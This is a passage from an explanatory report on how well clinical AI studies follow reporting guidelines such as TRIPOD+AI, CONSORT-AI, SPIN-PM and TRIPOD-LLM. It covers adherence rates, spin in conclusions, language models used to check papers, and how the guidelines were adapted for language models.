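*Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (de Kanter, Kaul and colleagues, March 2026) presents a standard scoring tool for TRIPOD+AI. The tool splits the guideline into 37 main items and 136 smaller elements, and has separate forms for studies that develop a model, evaluate one or do both. Some of the scoring is automatic. If reviewers adopt the tool, they can compare reporting across specialties and over time, but they still can't compare the new scores directly with the many older ones based on the 2015 checklist.

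A standard compliance percentage usually gives every item the same weight, so leaving out the funding source lowers a paper's score as much as leaving out the eligibility criteria. Results for individual items are more useful than the total for judging the scope of a claim. They are safer to compare within one review than across reviews, because the same people applied the same rules.

### Prediction models

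The review of 152 studies provides a baseline from before TRIPOD+AI. It applied the strict rule to the first machine learning model described in each paper.

| What authors reported in full | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 94.7% |
| Overall interpretation of the results | 81.6% |
| Study setting | 70% |
| Eligibility criteria | 69% |
| Differences between development and validation data | 53% of the 19 studies where this applied |
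| Definition of the outcome | 47% |
| Potential clinical use and implications for research | 40% |
| Key study dates | 37% |
| Characteristics of participants | 25% |
| Predictive performance | 6% |

Most papers reported where the patients came from and who was eligible, but more than half did not specify exactly what the model predicted. That is a serious omission, given how much the Epic Sepsis Model's results depended on the definition of sepsis. Nearly every paper included a statement of limitations, but this doesn't establish that the conclusions stayed within those limits.

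Many papers outside the 6% for predictive performance still gave some results. About 70% of the studies reported a measure of discrimination, but only 12.5% reported calibration, so readers of most of the papers could not check whether the predicted risks were accurate.

Reporting was already poor for conventional prediction models. *Poor reporting of multivariable prediction model studies* covers conventional models published before TRIPOD and gives a median adherence of 44%, not far above the 38.7% for machine learning. The 2015 checklist had little direct influence on the machine learning studies, since only five of the 152 mentioned following it.

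More recent reviews have begun to use TRIPOD+AI, although most of the papers they cover are older than the guideline. Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, scored 71 models from 53 studies. Average adherence was 28.4% for machine learning models, scored on TRIPOD+AI, and 38.1% for conventional models, scored on the older, shorter TRIPOD. The ten-point gap may be due as much to the different checklists as to the different kinds of model. Almost all the studies were published in 2020 or 2021, too early to follow TRIPOD+AI, which came out in 2024.

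In oncology, a review of 45 machine learning studies published between February 2024 and January 2025 found much better reporting of the basics. All 45 described their data sources and eligibility criteria and defined their outcomes. But 93% did not compare the development and evaluation data on key predictors, 96% did not report how performance varied (for example, between hospitals), and 91% did not specify what expertise users would need. The reviewers may have marked generously, because they found that the studies consistently documented the flow of participants, which only 4% of the 152 earlier studies had done in full.

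Other reviews from 2025 and 2026 point the same way:

- *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, which covers 28 studies in cancer care, gives an average TRIPOD+AI adherence of 60%. All 28 defined their outcomes, but only five adequately covered items that included variation in performance.
- *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* covers 75 studies of patients with sepsis in intensive care. A c statistic was available for 64, but only 38 reported calibration, and three reported a prospective evaluation.
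- *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* covers nine studies of breast cancer pathology reports. All nine fully reported eligibility criteria, while only one fully reported how the researchers had addressed fairness.

Researchers now seem fairly good at describing the people and data in their studies, but they are much worse at reporting how those people differ from others and where the model performs less well. Reporting those differences and weaknesses requires extra analyses, whereas researchers can write down their eligibility criteria from memory.

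### Trials of AI systems

The median of 90% for the 65 trials partly reflects researchers' long familiarity with the general CONSORT checklist, which supplied 37 of the 51 items. On the 14 items specific to AI, the median was 86%. Zhong and colleagues scored 19 primary care trials on those 14 items alone and found that authors had adequately reported 65% of the items.

| CONSORT-AI item | 65 trials across medicine | 19 primary care trials |
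|---|---|---|
| Intended use, in the title or abstract | 100% | 100% |
| 5(v) What the system produces | 100% | 79% |
| 5(vi) How the output contributed to decisions | 100% | 74% |
| 25 Access to the system or its code | 42% | 16% |
| 5(i) Version of the algorithm | 20% | 63% |

Every trial in both reviews stated what the system was for. But four in five of the 65 trials did not identify the version tested, so a hospital considering one of those systems cannot tell whether the trial result applies to the software now on sale. Only 42% stated whether and how anyone could obtain the system or its code, so other researchers would often struggle to check the results.

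The primary care trials reported the AI version more often, but did worse on most other AI items. One possible reason is that eight of the 19 trials tested language models, which developers usually release under version names. Zhong and colleagues may also have accepted a looser description as a version. Both reviews found that authors often neglect input quality and error analysis. Only five of the 19 primary care trials gave criteria for input data, two explained how they handled poor or missing inputs, and two covered performance errors. Most of these reports would therefore have left out a problem like the rejected photographs in the Thai eye clinics.

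Some of the low scores may have arisen because trial authors were unsure what the checklist items required. Even the reviewers of the 65 trials, who worked with CONSORT-AI authors, disagreed about whether certain passages described criteria for inputs (item 4a(ii)) or the handling of poor inputs (item 5(iii)). They also found it hard to define a performance error for a system that delivers counselling, where a bad answer may be difficult to recognise unless it is obvious nonsense.

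Siddiqui and colleagues found only three items that all 15 of the earlier trials reported fully, and three of those trials omitted more than half the checklist. The 90% may not reflect progress since then, because that study scored partial reporting separately and used a different sample. Within the 65 trials, the reviewers found no significant relationship between publication date and completeness.

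Journals have done little to promote CONSORT-AI. The 65 trials appeared in 52 journals. Two of these journals required authors to use CONSORT-AI and one recommended it, while 28 required the general CONSORT checklist.

No comparable review of adherence to DECIDE-AI or STARD-AI appears to exist yet. STARD-AI is a little over a year old, so few published studies could have followed it from the start. A review of deep learning studies of diagnosis provides some evidence on the older requirements in STARD-AI, although it used its own scoring form. It found that authors often failed to report patients' demographics, disease severity and flow through the study, which makes spectrum effects hard to detect.

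### Authors who cite a guideline

Papers that cite a guideline tend to score higher on adherence. Among the 65 AI trials, median adherence was 96% for the ten that reported using CONSORT-AI, 92% for the nine that used only general CONSORT, and 84% for the 41 that mentioned no guideline. *Reporting Quality of Studies Developing and Validating Melanoma Prediction Models* reports 75% adherence for studies that claimed to follow TRIPOD and 56% for the rest, but only three studies claimed to follow it.

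These comparisons are confounded because careful researchers, or teams with an experienced statistician, are probably more likely to look up a guideline and also to write a complete report. Their reports might have been just as complete without the guideline.

Papers can cite a reporting guideline and still follow it only in part. *Citation and adherence to TRIPOD guidelines by published radiological prognostic models* (Hameed, Dwyer-Hemmings and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 140 papers on regression models in three leading radiology journals. Six cited TRIPOD, and their median adherence was 64%, compared with 57% for all 140. Only one paper included a completed checklist, and its adherence was 52%.

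Comparisons between journals have the same weakness. The two journals that required CONSORT-AI published two trials between them, and these were the only trials in the review to score 100%. Two trials are far too few to support a conclusion. Both journals are also *Lancet* titles, which can choose among many submissions, so the scores may reflect better papers rather than the requirement.

The same review also found that trials in journals that required general CONSORT had a median score of 86% on the AI-specific items, compared with 79% elsewhere. General CONSORT does not contain those items, so its checklist cannot have prompted authors to report them. The reviewers suggest that these journals may have stricter editors. The journals may also attract more careful authors.

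### Before and after a guideline

Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues scored papers in seven leading general medical journals from before and after the original TRIPOD was published, 32 from 2012 to 2014 and 38 from 2016 and 2017. Comparing papers by date avoids sorting authors by whether they cited the guideline.

Average adherence was 74% before TRIPOD and 76% after it. The 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 7, which makes a large early improvement unlikely in these journals but doesn't rule out a modest one. Reporting improved on 16 items and worsened on 17. Among papers published after 2015, neither citing TRIPOD nor appearing in a journal that required it was associated with more complete reporting.

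The requirement may not have been much of a test, because the researchers checked the journals' instructions when they wrote their own paper, and some rules could have been newer than the articles. Only five of the 38 later papers included a completed checklist. Those five averaged 80%, perhaps again because their authors were more careful.

Some research methods did improve over the same period. For example, the share of papers that reported calibration rose from 66% to 87%. The researchers warn that they cannot attribute any of the changes to TRIPOD, because other things changed too. The later group contained more studies of prognosis and fewer of diagnosis.

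Singh (2025), in *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality*, made a similar comparison for TRIPOD+AI, using 522 abstracts on AI prediction models in orthopaedics, 214 from the 18 months before the guideline and 308 from the 18 months after it.

| What the abstract reported | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A performance measure | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| Numbers of participants and outcome events | 32.7% | 39.9% |
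| Confidence intervals or similar for performance | 18.7% | 16.6% |
| Study registration | 0.5% | 1.0% |

None of these changes was statistically significant, and no abstract in either period met all four items. Nearly every abstract included a performance figure, but about five in six of the later ones did not indicate how uncertain it was.

The study is weak evidence against TRIPOD+AI. Many of the later papers were probably finished before April 2024, when the guideline appeared. One person scored all the abstracts, and the full papers may contain more detail. But the study suggests that publishing a checklist has no quick effect by itself.

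Reporting can improve only slightly even over a longer interval. In *The reporting of prognostic prediction models for obstetric care was poor*, median adherence to TRIPOD was 43.9% for papers from 2011 to 2015 and 46.7% for those from 2016 to 2020. Evidence on other guidelines is mixed. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* describes some improvement in the reporting of diagnostic studies after the first STARD, especially in journals that adopted it, but also cites a systematic review of nine guidelines that could not establish whether journals' endorsement made reports more complete.

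### Randomised tests of checklists

Randomly assigning authors to use a checklist removes the bias that arises when careful authors are more likely to choose one. Researchers have run several randomized experiments with CONSORT and related guidelines, but none of those described here tested CONSORT-AI or TRIPOD+AI.

The most favourable result comes from Barnes, Boutron and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of an online writing aid tool*. They gave 41 master's and doctoral students the protocols of real trials and four hours to write six parts of a methods section. For three randomly chosen parts, the students saw the relevant CONSORT items, a list of details to include and examples of good reporting, while for the other three they saw only an empty text box. Assessors who did not know which parts the students had written with help checked for key details chosen in advance.

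Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT)*, tested a checklist during the normal revision of papers for 46 journals. Authors received either a CONSORT checklist customised to their type of trial or only a tool for drawing a participant flow diagram. Neither the authors nor the editors knew who was in which group.

Speich and colleagues tried reminding peer reviewers instead. In one experiment, they emailed reviewers of trial reports a list of ten important CONSORT items that authors often omit, and asked them to request anything missing. In a second, they did the same for trial protocols, using SPIRIT, the guideline that SPIRIT-AI extends.

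Struthers, Harwood and colleagues tried to reach authors earlier (*There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, 2025). They sent some authors a document to use while writing, with guideline items built into the headings, and the others received a recommendation of which guideline to use.

| Experiment | Manuscripts analysed | Score with help | Score without | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
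|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tool, Barnes and colleagues | 41, each written partly with the tool | 7.1 out of 10 | 5.0 out of 10 | 2.1 points (1.5 to 2.7) |
| Custom checklist, Hopewell and colleagues | 197 | 51% | 47% | 4 percentage points (−2 to 10) |
| Reminders about trial reports, Speich and colleagues | 243 | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.7 percentage points (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| Reminders about protocols, Speich and colleagues | 178 | 46.1% | 45.6% | 0.5 percentage points (−5.2 to 6.3) |
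| Article template, Struthers and colleagues | 37 | 57% | 50% | 7 percentage points (−5 to 18) |

Only the students clearly benefited. They worked under supervision on a set exercise, and few had written about a trial before. Experienced authors may already know what the prompts cover, or may ignore the prompts when unsupervised.

Hopewell and colleagues had hoped to raise completeness by 15 percentage points. Their confidence interval makes an effect that large unlikely, although a smaller one is possible. The template experiment is much less informative, because only 37 of its 130 participants returned a manuscript and the interval includes both a small harm and a large benefit. Its scores also depended on how partly reported items were marked. When Struthers and colleagues counted these items as reported, the averages rose to 75% and 71%, and the gap between the groups shrank.

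In the custom checklist trial, Hopewell and colleagues had to exclude 39% of the manuscripts, mainly because they were not reports of randomised trials. Cobo and González (2016) point out in *Taking advantage of unexpected WebCONSORT results* that editorial staff had selected those papers despite clear instructions. In nearly a quarter of the remaining manuscripts, authors chose an unsuitable CONSORT extension or missed one they needed. CONSORT-AI is also an extension, so it can help only if authors and editors recognise that it applies.

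The researchers tested whether an extra prompt helped, not what would happen if CONSORT had never existed. Except in the experiment with students, the comparison groups could still consult the guidelines, and many journals already recommended them. The results therefore do not show that reporting guidelines are useless. A journal that refuses to review a paper until its authors supply the missing information might also achieve more than one that sends a reminder.

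### Checking adherence with language models

Checking a paper by hand can take hours, which is one reason editors rarely do it thoroughly. Researchers have tested whether language models could do some of the work. *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) reports a test of six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 41 trials of AI systems. The researchers used each model to identify which of 11 CONSORT-AI items were reported in the text of each trial. They compared the answers with those in an earlier published review, then with their own reading of the trials.

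The best model, a version of GPT-4, agreed with the earlier review on 86.5% of items and with the researchers on 81.6%. The weakest, a version of GPT-3.5, agreed on 62% and 63%, respectively. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many items the trials reported. In the review of 65 trials, the median score on the AI-specific items was 86%, so a program that answered "reported" every time would have agreed with the reviewers about as often as the best model did in this study.

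The human answers were also an imperfect standard. The researchers and the earlier reviewers had a kappa of 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so no model could fully match both groups. On the criteria for input data, the six models averaged only 48.8% agreement, about what random guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question. Input data is one of the two items that the reviewers of the 65 trials had trouble telling apart, so clearer wording might help both people and software.

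The paper also mislabels precision, or positive predictive value, as "recall". The figure is the number of items a model correctly marked as reported, divided by all the items it marked as reported. An editor would need to know the model's true recall, or sensitivity, before sending authors a list of supposed omissions.

The researchers found no invented quotations in the best model's answers. In 29 of the 41 trials, however, at least one passage it chose as evidence did not exactly match the passage the researchers had chosen. They concluded that people still needed to supervise the work. The test took place in April 2024, and current models are far more capable, so the scores are a poor guide to what automated checking could achieve now.

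A better model could detect that a paper gives no algorithm version, or that its abstract and methods describe different populations. But it would still have only the paper's text to work from, and the text alone can't show whether the team tested the version it named.

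## Whether reported limits restrain the conclusions

A paper can describe its patients, setting and limitations in full and still recommend the model for people it was never tested on. A reporting guideline that requires authors to write down a study's limits might make them more cautious about its conclusions, but there is little evidence that this happens. Guidelines could also require conclusions to match the results, though most of the clinical ones don't.

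### What authors have to discuss

In a paper's discussion section, authors interpret their results and explain what should follow from them. CONSORT-AI adds no items to this section because Liu and colleagues judged that the general items in CONSORT 2010 would also suit AI trials. The other clinical guidelines have their own discussion items.

| Guideline | Interpretation | Limitations and generalisability | Use in practice |
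|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | 25 Overall interpretation, including fairness | 26 Limitations and their effects; 27c Next steps for research | 27a Handling of poor inputs; 27b Users' role and expertise |
| CONSORT 2010, used with CONSORT-AI | 22 Interpretation consistent with the results | 20 Limitations; 21 Generalisability | None |
| CONSORT 2025 | 29 Interpretation consistent with the results | 30 Limitations, including generalisability | None |
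| DECIDE-AI | None | IX Strengths and limitations | 15 Whether the results support the intended use; 16 Safety and errors |
| STARD-AI | None | 33 Limitations, including generalisability | 34 Implications for practice; 35 Ethics and fairness |

Most of these items require authors to discuss a subject but don't limit what they may conclude. Item 26 of TRIPOD+AI, for example, requires them to discuss limitations, such as an unrepresentative sample or missing data, and the effects on bias, uncertainty and generalisability. Item 27c requires them to discuss what future research should establish about where the model applies. Suppose authors wrote: "All our records came from one hospital, so our estimates may be too optimistic for other hospitals, and researchers should test the model there. Emergency departments can now use it to decide whom to admit." The first sentence addresses both items,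 and no item rules out the recommendation in the second.

Collins and colleagues note in TRIPOD+AI that prediction studies are prone to overinterpretation, and they drew on reviews of this problem when drafting candidate items. Yet the final checklist has no item requiring conclusions to stay within the evidence. Its separate list for abstracts has an item on the overall interpretation but none on limitations, so authors can follow it exactly and still leave every caveat out of the abstract, which is the part most people read.

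CONSORT is stricter because its phrase "Interpretation consistent with results" is the only wording in the table that directly limits what authors may conclude. Calling a system effective after its trial found no benefit would break this rule. But the item doesn't explain how to judge consistency, and authors who overinterpret their results may sincerely believe they have followed it.

CONSORT 2010 also had a separate item on generalisability. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* deleted that item and moved generalisability into item 30, on limitations, alongside bias, imprecision and the risks of running many analyses. Authors are still required to address it, but they could now overlook it more easily, since a paragraph about a small sample may look like a complete answer to item 30. This matters for AI trials because CONSORT-AI relied on the general checklist to cover generalisability.

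DECIDE-AI's item 15 comes closest to a check on claims about use. To satisfy it, authors have to discuss whether their results support the system's intended use, but they can answer either no or yes, even if the evidence for a yes is weak.

Item 34 of the STARD-AI checklist is looser. It covers the implications for practice, including the test's intended use and clinical role. EQUATOR Network's *27. Implications for Practice*, which explains the same item in the older STARD checklist, advises discussing the consequences of the findings in light of the test's purpose and place in care. Authors who tested software only on stored images could follow this advice by describing how hospitals should deploy the software. REFORMS has a question about where the findings should not hold, but it also leaves the wording of the conclusion to the authors.

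### How often conclusions go beyond the evidence

Spin is reporting that leads readers to a more favourable view than the design and results support. It need not be deliberate. *SPIN-PM* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2024) attributes it partly to inexperience and partly to journals and funders that favour positive, novel results.

Spin can change how beneficial clinicians think a treatment is. *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 clinicians read abstracts of cancer trials with and without spin, and rated the treatment as more beneficial when there was spin.

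Two reviews have measured spin in machine learning prediction studies. The larger one, *Systematic review finds "spin" practices and poor reporting standards* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2023), covers 152 studies from 2018 and 2019.

| What the reviewers found | Papers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main text recommended clinical use without external validation | 74 of 133 (56%) | 47% to 64% |
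| Abstract recommended clinical use without external validation | 20 of the 21 that recommended it (95%) | 77% to almost 100% |
| Main text gave discrimination with no measure of uncertainty | 53 of 81 (65%) | 55% to 75% |
| Abstract gave discrimination with no measure of uncertainty | 53 of 71 (75%) | 63% to 83% |

The 95% figure is less alarming than it looks because only 21 abstracts, about one paper in seven, recommended clinical use. Most of the unsupported recommendations were in the main text.

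External validation is also an imperfect test of whether a recommendation is justified. It is too lenient because a single test at one other hospital keeps a paper out of the count, even though one such test provides little evidence about other places. It can be too strict for a model that a hospital built only for its own patients, since a later test at the same hospital might be enough. However, a recommendation for general use needs evidence from elsewhere.

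*Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 62 papers published between January and early September 2019. Of these, 35 (56%) used an overly strong or leading word in the title, abstract, results, discussion or conclusion. In 27%, the methods and results sections were inconsistent because of extra analyses or selective reporting.

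The oncology review also found that 32 of 36 applicable papers compared their own models in the discussion, and most of these relied on discrimination to support the comparison. As the EuroSCORE example showed, a model can discriminate well and still badly overestimate risk, so a claim that one model is "better" may hold for only one aspect of performance.

Most of these oncology models had little or no testing on outside patients. *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods*, a companion review with the same search dates and number of papers, classifies 48 of the 62 as development only and 14 as development with validation. If the two reviews cover the same papers, at least 21 of the 35 with overly strong wording reported no validation beyond the development study.

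No one seems to have published a similar count for clinical AI papers written since TRIPOD+AI, and recent measurements come from other kinds of research. *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports possible or probable spin in 296 of 663 psychiatry abstracts (45%), including 230 of 529 abstracts of randomised trials (43%). Spin was less common in more recent reports. The physiotherapy review found spin in the abstracts of 97% of trials.

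These figures suggest that a rule like CONSORT's is not enough by itself. CONSORT applies to trials in every specialty, and its 2010 version already had the item on consistent interpretation. But some of the trials may predate that version, and some authors may never have used the checklist.

### Limitations and recommendations in the same papers

*Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2022) is the adherence review in which 94.7% of machine learning papers reported their limitations. Its abstract gives that figure for interpretation of the results instead, but the results section lists 144 papers for limitations and 124 for interpretation.

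This review and the 2023 review of spin almost certainly cover the same 152 papers. The same 11 researchers wrote both. They searched the same database for the same two years, and in both reviews 38% of the studies concerned diagnosis and 62% prognosis. The denominator of 133 also fits, because 19 of the 152 studies externally validated the model they had developed, leaving 133 that did not.

Only eight papers did not report their limitations, while 74 recommended clinical use of a model without external validation. At least 66 of those 74 therefore reported limitations and still made the recommendation, so acknowledging limitations does not stop authors from making it.

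Many of the papers also seem to leave out the research that should come before clinical use. Only 61 of the 152 papers fully covered the item on potential clinical use and implications for future research. Since 74 papers recommended clinical use, at least 13 did so without fully covering that item, perhaps because they left out the further research.

The contrast does not show that limitations sections are useless. Authors who wrote one might have drawn even stronger conclusions without it, and the eight papers without one are too few for a comparison. The contrast also does not show that authors ignored limitations they had named, because they could have reported a small sample without mentioning that nobody had tested the model elsewhere. Even TRIPOD+AI's item on limitations does not include lack of external validation among its examples.

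The figures also reveal little about the effect of TRIPOD, because so few of these papers mentioned following it.

*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, a newer review, shows a similar gap. All 28 studies reported their limitations, but only four adequately covered an item the reviewers label "generalizability or external validation". The label is confusing, because they also credit 17 studies with external validation. The figure of four probably refers to TRIPOD+AI's item 27c, on next steps for research. If so, most of the studies acknowledged weaknesses without explaining what those weaknesses meant for use in other settings.

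### SPIN-PM and its two-step test

Reporting guidelines help authors decide what to write, but there is much less guidance on how to write it. Andaur Navarro and colleagues developed the SPIN-PM framework (PM stands for "prediction models") to help fill that gap. A panel of eight researchers agreed on its content in online meetings in 2021, without a Delphi survey. It describes seven spin practices in two categories.

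| Category | Practice |
|---|---|
| Misleading interpretation | Ignoring reasons why the performance figures may be too high, such as a small sample |
| Misleading interpretation | Defending the design or methods more strongly than the evidence allows |
| Misleading interpretation | Describing the model or its performance in emphatic terms, such as "clearly shows" |
| Misleading interpretation | Describing the model or its performance in unjustified positive terms, such as "superior" |
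| Misleading transportability | Recommending routine use without mentioning the need for external validation |
| Misleading transportability | Dismissing a model because it did poorly in one validation sample |
| Misleading transportability | Extending the claim to another outcome, setting or population without testing it there |

In one published example of the second practice, authors warned that common ways of handling missing data, including multiple imputation, could bias their results, and then used a different method. But the references they cited for this warning recommended multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several plausible values, and contained no evidence on the method the authors chose.

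Dismissing an existing model is also spin if the evidence is weak. Researchers who want to publish a new model have a reason to make the old one look bad. A single poor result may come from a different mix of patients, and adjusting the old model to the new population might have fixed it.

SPIN-PM also lists 14 facilitators of spin, which are reporting practices that force readers to make assumptions. For example, authors may leave out confidence intervals, report discrimination but not calibration, or leave unclear whether a figure comes from the data used to build the model. The panel classed selective reporting as a facilitator because researchers rarely publish a protocol for a prediction study. Without one, readers can't tell whether the authors planned an analysis or chose it for its result.

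To identify spin, a reader first looks for a statement that fits one of the seven practices, then checks whether the study's design and results support it. If they don't, the statement is spin. If the paper gives too little information to tell, the practice may still be a facilitator.

One of SPIN-PM's published examples comes from a study of fatty liver disease, which concluded that a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, "would be best option to implement a system for predicting fatty liver disease patients". This fits the fifth practice in the table because the study recommended a clinical system without mentioning external validation. The second step confirms the mismatch, since the study developed the model but did not test it on outside patients.

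The authors introduced the claim with "Our finding suggests", but this hedge does not solve the problem. It makes the recommendation sound less certain without telling readers what evidence is missing. A better version would be:

"The random forest was the most accurate of the models we compared on data from our development study. We have not tested it on patients from elsewhere, so we do not yet recommend it for clinical use."

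This rewrite assumes that the random forest performed best in the comparison. The authors should also give its accuracy with a confidence interval. The new version is longer, but a doctor could no longer mistake the best model on one dataset for one that is ready to use.

As with PROBAST+AI, the second step works only if researchers have reported what they did. Reporting guidelines can therefore make overclaims easier to detect even if they do little to prevent them.

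### Whether readers can agree on what counts as spin

Judging wording can be subjective. SPIN-PM lists "better" and "novel" among potential signs of spin, but both words can be accurate. For example, a model with a higher c statistic than its rival is better on that measure. SPIN-PM's developers concede that assessments "will remain partially subjective", and advise researchers who use it in systematic reviews to measure how well assessors agree.

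SPIN-PM gives no measurement of how often assessors agree. It reports that two earlier reviews helped determine which practices assessors could reliably identify, but it doesn't state how often the assessors in those reviews agreed. Independent evidence is also scarce, because the same seven people helped write SPIN-PM and both 2023 reviews. Another team might count more or fewer cases in the same papers.

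SPIN-PM also blurs its own definition of spin by saying that researchers may "appropriately use spin" to make the findings of well-conducted, important studies stand out. If spin means going beyond what a study supports, it is hard to see how it could be appropriate. The phrase may only mean that researchers can emphasise a strong result, which the definition allows.

Disagreement about definitions may help explain why estimates range from 43% of psychiatry trials to 97% of trials in robotic physiotherapy. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (2026), a study of cancer trials, attributes such variation to how hard it is to tell a balanced presentation from an attempt to mislead.

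Language models could apply one definition more consistently. In the psychiatry study, the model scored 60 abstracts with known answers four times each, and 230 of the 240 scores were correct. It caught every case of spin (100% sensitivity), so all ten errors were false alarms, and its specificity was 91%. If those rates held for the 663 abstracts, about 36 of the 296 it flagged would be false alarms, and the true share with spin would be about 39% instead of 45%. But the test only measured agreement with one set of answers, and different experts might have given different ones. Accuracy on the 663 abstracts could also be lower if the 60 test abstracts were unusually clear-cut.

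The objection is stronger for overly strong wording than for recommendations made without external validation. Readers may disagree about whether "excellent" is too strong for a given c statistic, so the finding that 56% of oncology papers used overly strong words is fairly subjective. Whether a study included an external validation is much closer to a matter of fact. Assessors still have to decide what counts as a recommendation, but the 74 papers that recommended clinical use without external validation are better evidence of overclaiming. An editor could ask authors who recommend clinical use to cite the external validation that supports it, without having to judge their wording.

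## How the guidelines were extended to language models in medicine

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn to predict the next word in a text and can then answer questions, write letters or summarise medical records. The TRIPOD+AI panel voted on its final items in July 2022, almost five months before ChatGPT came out. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider language models and that the guideline is mainly for non-generative models, which produce a score or a category instead of new text. They expect many of its principles to apply to generative AI too. However, some of the items are hard to apply to a system that generates text.

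### Why the older items don't fit

Researchers can check a sepsis model's score against what happened to the patient, but a discharge letter written by a language model has no single correct version to check it against. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, warn that most automated measures score such text by its similarity to a reference text and may miss factual errors. Suppose the reference text is "The scan shows no sign of cancer" and the model writes "The scan shows sign of cancer". Six of the seven words match, but the meaning is the opposite. Human assessors would notice that mistake, but their judgements on subtler points are subjective, so the result depends partly on who the assessors were.

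Results also depend on the prompt, the question or instruction given to the model. A score therefore describes a model with a particular prompt, much as the accuracy of x-ray software describes it at a particular threshold. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, a review of radiology research, explains that a model can respond differently even to the same prompt because it chooses its words partly at random. Suppose a chatbot answers a question safely 80% of the time. A researcher who asks once will probably record a safe answer, but if five patients ask, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them gets an unsafe answer.

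The version of the system is also harder to establish. Hospitals knew whether they had the first or second Epic Sepsis Model, but the provider of a public chatbot can change the model behind it without telling anyone. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, a study of advice for parents about vitamin D deficiency, notes that the same chatbot name may refer to different underlying models over time.

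Researchers testing a commercial model usually don't know exactly what text its developers trained it on. If they test it on published exam questions, the answers may already be in its training data, which is a form of data leakage. A hospital that trains its own sepsis model can check for overlap between its training and test patients, but an outside team can't do this for a model whose training data are secret.

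Finally, a language model has no single intended use. The same model might translate a leaflet, suggest a diagnosis and draft a letter to an insurer, although its developers did not design it specifically for any of these tasks. Evidence that it translates well does not show that it can diagnose well, so researchers must define the intended use for each study.

### TRIPOD-LLM

TRIPOD-LLM, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, extends TRIPOD+AI to studies that develop, adapt or evaluate language models in healthcare. It has 19 main items and 50 subitems.

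TRIPOD-LLM is modular, so the items that apply depend on the study. Authors choose from four research designs: developing a new model, studying methods such as prompting techniques, evaluating an existing model, or evaluating a model as part of a clinical workflow. They then choose from nine tasks, including summarisation, translation, classification and predicting patients' outcomes. The TRIPOD-LLM website filters the checklist to match these choices. Gallifant and colleagues count 14 main items and 32 subitems that apply to every study.

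For example, a team that compares how well two models summarise discharge notes would report how it prepared the notes (item 10) and what kinds of errors the summaries contained (item 7a). If the team then deployed one model on a ward, it would also report whether it had a protocol (item 14c), whether it registered the study (item 14d) and how it involved patients (item 15). A team that only studied a new prompting method could omit the target population and intended use (item 3b).

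Most of the filtering depends on the research design, and only three subitems in the published checklist depend on the task. Item 6c covers the settings used to generate text, including temperature, which controls how random the output is. Oddly, it applies to evaluations of existing models in general but not to evaluations in clinical workflows, where a change in settings could affect patients. Authors can choose more than one design, so a careful team would probably report the settings anyway.

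Several items deal with identifying the system. Under item 6a, authors report the model's name, version and last training date. Under item 7c, those evaluating a closed-source model, which they can use only through its provider, report the date they ran it. Readers then know which period the results come from, even if the provider later changes the model without announcing it. However, the date alone doesn't let anyone repeat the study, because the provider may have withdrawn the old model. Gallifant and colleagues also advise authors to state whether the model was frozen or could change during data collection. CONSORT-AI's panel had left continuously changing systems for a later version of the guideline.

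Authors can satisfy the items on training data without knowing what the model was trained on. They describe the sources of the data (5a) and the dates of the oldest and newest text (5c), so that readers can judge whether the test might have been in the training data. But the checklist includes "unknown" as an example of a data source, and authors who test someone else's model may state that the developers have not provided the information. This is honest and should make readers more cautious about a high score, but it does not show whether there was leakage.

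Gallifant and colleagues published TRIPOD-LLM eight months after registering it with the EQUATOR Network in May 2024, while TRIPOD+AI took almost five years. They concede that their shortened Delphi survey may have limited the consensus and the range of views. To compensate, they made TRIPOD-LLM a living document. An expert panel is to meet every three months to consider changing, merging, splitting or retiring items, and they ask authors to cite the version they used. These updates should keep the checklist current, but they complicate adherence studies. Reviewers will have to match each paper to the right version so that they don't fault it for omitting items added after its publication.

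### CHART

The published TRIPOD-LLM checklist includes chatbots as one of its nine tasks but has no items specifically for them. Even item 7a, on the quality of generated text, lists question-answering, summarisation and three other tasks but not conversation. A more specialised guideline, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART, 2025), covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. In a typical study, researchers ask several public chatbots a set of questions, and experts grade the answers.

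*A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models* shows how researchers apply CHART. The study tested answers to Chinese-language questions about vision loss caused by brain disease. Following CHART, the researchers recorded model identifiers, how they accessed each model, testing dates, prompts and how they evaluated the answers. They recorded these details as they went along, which matters because nobody can look up afterwards which model a website was running on a given day. According to the vitamin D study, CHART also covers the reference standard, archived responses and potentially harmful answers.

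| Information | TRIPOD-LLM | CHART |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 6a Name, version and last date of training | Model identifiers |
| Date of query | 7c Date of use, for closed-source models | Dates of testing |
| Prompts | 9a How researchers designed and chose them; 9b Data used to develop them | How researchers developed the prompts and put them to the chatbot |
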